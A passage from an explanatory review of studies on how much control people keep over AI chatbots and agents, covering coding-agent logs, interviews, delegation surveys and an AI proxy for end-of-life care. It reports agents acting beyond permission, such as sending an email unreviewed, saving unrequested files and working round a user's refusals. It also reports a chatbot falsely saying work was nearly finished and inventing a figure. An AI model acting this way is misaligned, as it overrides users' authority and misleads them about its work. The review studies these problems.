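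Programmers interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns. In about 46% of turns, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. Anthropic's interruption rates don't count these later objections. The objections were about as common when the agent wrote nearly all the code, which is strong evidence that these programmers had not surrendered their judgment to it. But they are early adopters who agreed to make their work public, and may be more careful than most.

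The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had found that questions were more common than interruptions, and called such questions an important kind of oversight. The two studies may have counted questions differently, and the public logs run to September 2026, several months later than Anthropic's. If the lower figure is typical, people mostly have to notice problems themselves.

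That task is growing. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that programmers kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. An automatic scanner detected 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in such sessions, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Other differences between the projects may explain some of the gap. But the gap is what one would expect if people object to faults they can see, such as a button that doesn't work, and miss those that only an attacker would look for.

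## Interviews and surveys on control gained and given up

Logs show how often programmers interrupt an agent, but they don't show whether the programmers wanted to give up the decisions they leave to it. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem, because a chat rarely shows whether a message Claude drafted is what the sender meant. Researchers can ask people directly in interviews and surveys. The answers are good evidence of what people want and how they explain their choices, but weaker evidence of what they can do or who makes the decisions.

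### What daily chatbot users say they gain

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants first kept a video diary of three notable experiences with AI, good or bad. In spring 2025 the researchers interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours, and many went through their recent chats during the interview. For 12 participants, a friend or relative joined for another hour, so the researchers could compare what people said about themselves with what someone close to them had noticed. The researchers later interviewed 12 participants again online.

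What people reported most often was a greater ability to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues sorted these gains into five dimensions.

| Dimension | Ability | A participant's example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Getting tasks done | Photographing a broken door to find out what one of its parts was called |
| Cognitive | Thinking clearly and forming opinions | Organising thoughts about philosophy |
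| Affective | Understanding and managing emotions | Calming down enough to judge a situation |
| Relational | Dealing with other people | Rehearsing an interview against a personality profile of the interviewer |
| Structural | Navigating and shaping institutions | Learning enough about autism to assess a son's clinicians |

Beacock and colleagues distinguish this broad sense of capacity from the feeling of control that psychologists measure in the laboratory. The sense of capacity is closest to a belief about what one can achieve. Some of these beliefs are easy to check, for example by seeing whether the door works. It is harder to check whether Charmaine, a participant in Singapore, was right to credit AI with her faster career and higher pay, since she might have done as well without it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory.

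Structural gains were the least common, and people who felt more capable rarely felt they had more influence over institutions. Elsa, a German actor and writer, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. Even the structural gains mostly helped people get through a system rather than change it, for example by putting a job description into simpler language. A chatbot can explain an autism diagnosis to one parent in an evening, but improving autism services takes what Bandura called collective agency. Some personal gains may also disappear as others catch up, because a better job application is less of an advantage once every applicant has one.

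Many participants also worried about losing abilities. Travis, an American who used AI to analyse data at work, had caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb". Such mixed feelings are common in Anthropic's much larger set of interviews, *What 81,000 people*, which covers 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 81% of them said AI had already taken a concrete step towards what they hoped for. People who valued AI for learning were three times as likely to worry about cognitive atrophy. According to DIGIT, 21.9% of all respondents were concerned about autonomy and agency, and 16.3% about cognitive atrophy.

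People can hope to learn from AI and also fear losing skill to it without contradicting themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who used the same assistant in different ways learned very different amounts.

### Why serious errors did not reduce use

Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was almost finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it. She felt AI had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, which mattered far more to her than this failure. Sal, a medical student, said "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place" after discovering that a chatbot had made up a key figure in some investment advice.

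Beacock and colleagues argue that such people are less concerned with whether the machine is reliable than with what using it does for them. They present this as a challenge to theories that people trust a machine more as it succeeds and abandon it when it fails. Their argument fits part of the 2017 model by Pickering and colleagues, in which use depends on self-efficacy as well as trust.

Continuing to use an unreliable tool can be sensible if it helps often enough, but Sal's case is more worrying because the error didn't make him more cautious. He noticed the invented figure only after a long exchange, and expecting errors doesn't make users any safer if they don't check for them.

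The study also can't show how often errors drive people away. Beacock and colleagues recruited daily chatbot users, so anyone who had given up chatbots after a failure like Rhonda's was unlikely to take part.

### Unstable lives and self-doubt

People whose circumstances were unpredictable reported the largest gains. Angela, an American, worked several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her personal trainer, nutritionist, adviser and "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends and interests, used AI mainly for administration, lesson planning and looking things up. He found it efficient but did not feel it had changed his life.

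Self-confidence also affected how people experienced using AI. Lila, who had doubted herself long before she used AI, would get stuck revising a work email with ChatGPT and then blame herself for the wasted time. Teddy, a confident salesman, switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck. Isaac, who already felt in charge of his life, reported no gain in agency.

Beacock and colleagues describe these patterns as tendencies and don't count how many people fit them. If the patterns are real, the people who feel they gain most may also be the most exposed to bad advice, since they consult the machine about more of their lives and have fewer friends to contradict it. Angela said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Sharma and colleagues might have rated some of her chats as potentially distorting her judgement, while she felt she was finally thinking clearly. Either could be right,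 and neither a rating nor an interview can settle whether she would, on reflection, endorse her decision to leave her partner.

Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the study and employed several of the researchers, though the paper reports the participants' fears at length. The interviews took place before AI agents were in wide use. Rhonda could see what her chatbot had failed to produce, whereas an agent might have sent the investors the wrong presentation.

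### How much of a task people would hand over

A later survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), dealt with agents directly. The researchers described everyday tasks to 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person considered one task, such as booking travel or coping with stress, from each of nine areas of life. The researchers argue that delegation has four aspects, which need not change together, but they asked people to rate only three.

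| Aspect | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | How much of the task they would want an AI to do | 3.1 out of 5 on average |
| Collaboration | How much collaboration with the AI the task would need | 3.2 out of 5 on average |
| Leadership | How far they would want the AI to lead a human-AI team | 2.7 out of 5 on average |
| Final authority | No rated question | 8.8% of usable written answers asked for review, approval, choice or a veto |

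People were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were that the AI should do nothing. Across all tasks, most answers fell between the extremes, with 16% "none" and 15% "the entire amount".

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of the important decisions. Some participants described exactly this, including one who wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". However, the 8.8% doesn't show how many people want to keep final authority. The researchers asked how the AI should perform the task, not who should have the last word, so many people may have taken their final say for granted. They also asked only people who wanted the AI to do at least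 something.

Trust was the strongest predictor of wanting automation. With other factors held constant, people who trusted the AI one point more wanted 0.47 points more automation. People also tended to want more automation if they wanted the AI to lead, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. People who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted less. Privacy concerns made no significant difference once the analysis included the other factors.

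The first two predictors explain less than they seem to, because trusting an AI to do a task and wanting it to take the lead is nearly the same as wanting it to do the task. The result for fulfilment is more informative because it doesn't depend on the AI being bad at anything. A person may want to write a story or plan a trip for the pleasure of doing it, and a more capable agent would not change that. But all the tasks were hypothetical. About 54% of the respondents also used language models at least daily, so people who avoid AI may answer differently.

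### How much involvement workers want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked similar questions about paid work. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated a total of 844 tasks from their own jobs. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers on average favoured letting an AI do the whole task, even after the researchers had prompted them to consider losing their jobs and whether they enjoyed the work. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks.

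The workers also placed each task on the Human Agency Scale, which members of the same group later applied to Claude chats. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership. Separately, 52 AI experts judged how much human involvement each task required with the technology of the time. Workers chose a higher level of involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for the remaining quarter.

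Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". They interpret the answers as how much involvement workers want, and warn of friction as AI improves. But a bookkeeper who answers "considerable" may want to stay involved, or may think that software makes mistakes. Wheeler and colleagues' question about collaboration was ambiguous in the same way, which may be why its answers didn't predict how much automation people wanted.

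Repeating the survey now could help show whether workers were describing what AI could do or expressing a wish to stay involved. AI has become much more capable since early 2025, so experts would presumably say that many tasks need less human involvement. If workers' answers fell as much as the experts' did, workers were probably describing what AI could do. If workers' answers stayed the same, they more likely wanted to stay involved or hadn't kept up with the technology. Asking workers whether they would want to be involved even if the AI never made mistakes would distinguish the two more clearly.

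### Errors or exceeded permission

People may not know what control they want to keep until an agent has taken it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task on several five-point scales.

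| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task. Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even if it did the job well. One student wrote that sending without a check was risky but that the agent "did a good job".

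The students' discomfort probably came more from actions that exceeded their permission than from errors, but the study doesn't fully separate the two. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some students may have wanted a preview because the message wasn't good enough. The researchers inferred regret from comments and never asked students to rate it. Asking about the riskiest part of a task also encourages people who regret nothing to name a risk.

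Whether the agent exceeded its permission is also debatable. The task was to draft and send an email, and at least one student had told the agent to send it once it was written, yet still thought it should have waited for a review. Permission to send an email may therefore not include permission to send a particular text. A traveller using a booking agent faces the same gap between a request and a specific choice. The agent more clearly exceeded its permission with the schedule, where eight students were surprised that it had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

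Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people object to actions that can't be undone and that others can see, rather than to high stakes as such. The assignment check had the highest stakes, yet students rarely wanted the agent to ask first. But in that task the agent only recommended a file and never submitted it, so there was little to ask about. The students also all did the tasks in the same order. A better comparison would have the agent also submit the assignment, with and without a preview.

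### Proxies for people who cannot object

Patients who have lost the capacity to decide can't correct a proxy, so some people record their wishes in advance, which is called advance care planning. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong et al., 2026) explored whether an AI could speak for such patients. In workshops, 15 people aged 40 or over told a system based on GPT-4o about their values and about how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and said whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart. After each decision, they saw what the AI would have chosen for them and why, and could give it feedback.

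Participants agreed with the AI in 65 of 75 decisions, or 87%. In nine of those 65, they had first chosen the opposite and switched after reading the AI's reasons. The AI therefore matched their first choice in only 56 decisions, or 75%, about as often as Claude matched people's gambles in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases, but those cases involved different decisions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

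The nine reversals could mean that the AI helped people understand what they wanted. One participant said it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". The reversals could also mean that people gave up their own view because the AI's explanation was fluent. Counting agreement afterwards makes the proxy look better in both cases, so it can't show which one happened. Asking the same people again a month later, without the AI's explanation, would be a better test.

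Participants imagined four roles for such a system: helping them decide, teaching them about the choices they might face, acting as a legal proxy, and acting as a proxy whose decisions a person must approve. They disagreed about how much authority it should have. One woman preferred it to relatives who would "want you to live no matter what". A man who had agreed with it in four of the five scenarios still said a machine could not make such a decision. Another participant wanted doctors to attempt resuscitation even if it was unlikely to work, so that her children would know they had tried.

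An AI proxy could extend a person's authority to a time when they would otherwise have none, unlike a booking agent, which takes over choices the traveller could make. But the workshop relied on participants to notice and correct the AI's mistakes, and they rejected its choice in ten decisions. In a real emergency, relatives or doctors would have to notice the mistakes, and they may disagree with the patient's wishes or know less about them than the AI does.

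Wishes also change. Participants pointed out that cost matters less at some stages of life, and that parents of young children may want treatment they would refuse at 88. A proxy that never updates may enforce an outdated wish, while one that keeps learning may drift from what the patient wanted. The patient can't correct either error. One participant said her confidence would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested the system. People can test a system this way only while they still have the capacity to judge its answers.

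### When stated wishes and behaviour differ

People's descriptions of how they use AI don't always match the records. Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals, including 1,000 from a general range of occupations. Of those 1,000, 65% said AI mainly worked with them on tasks and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In the company's analysis of actual Claude chats, the shares were 47% and 49%. People may overestimate their own part in the work, but the interviews and chats came from different people, and the chats don't show any rewriting done afterwards.

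All 125 creative professionals interviewed said they wanted to keep control of their work, yet many described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". These admissions are fairly convincing because people had little reason to invent them, especially to an AI interviewer.

Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what people want. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in a sample from December 2024 and January 2025. Some of those workers may not have known what AI could do, or their employers may have banned it. People can also choose something that doesn't serve their aims, as many did when they picked an AI to gamble for them in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

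The gap matters most for approval. Pochampally's students strongly agreed that they would prefer to approve an agent's important actions (4.60 out of 5), but in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40% to 67% of an agent's overreaching actions when it asked. People may want the power to refuse an action without wanting to review each request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company that treats every approval as a preference could give its agents permissions that users never meant to grant.

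Asking people can also show that a refusal had less effect than it appears to in a log. One practitioner in that study refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued in another way. A log would record several successful refusals, but the practitioner could not tell whether the agent was still staying within the limit the refusals had set.
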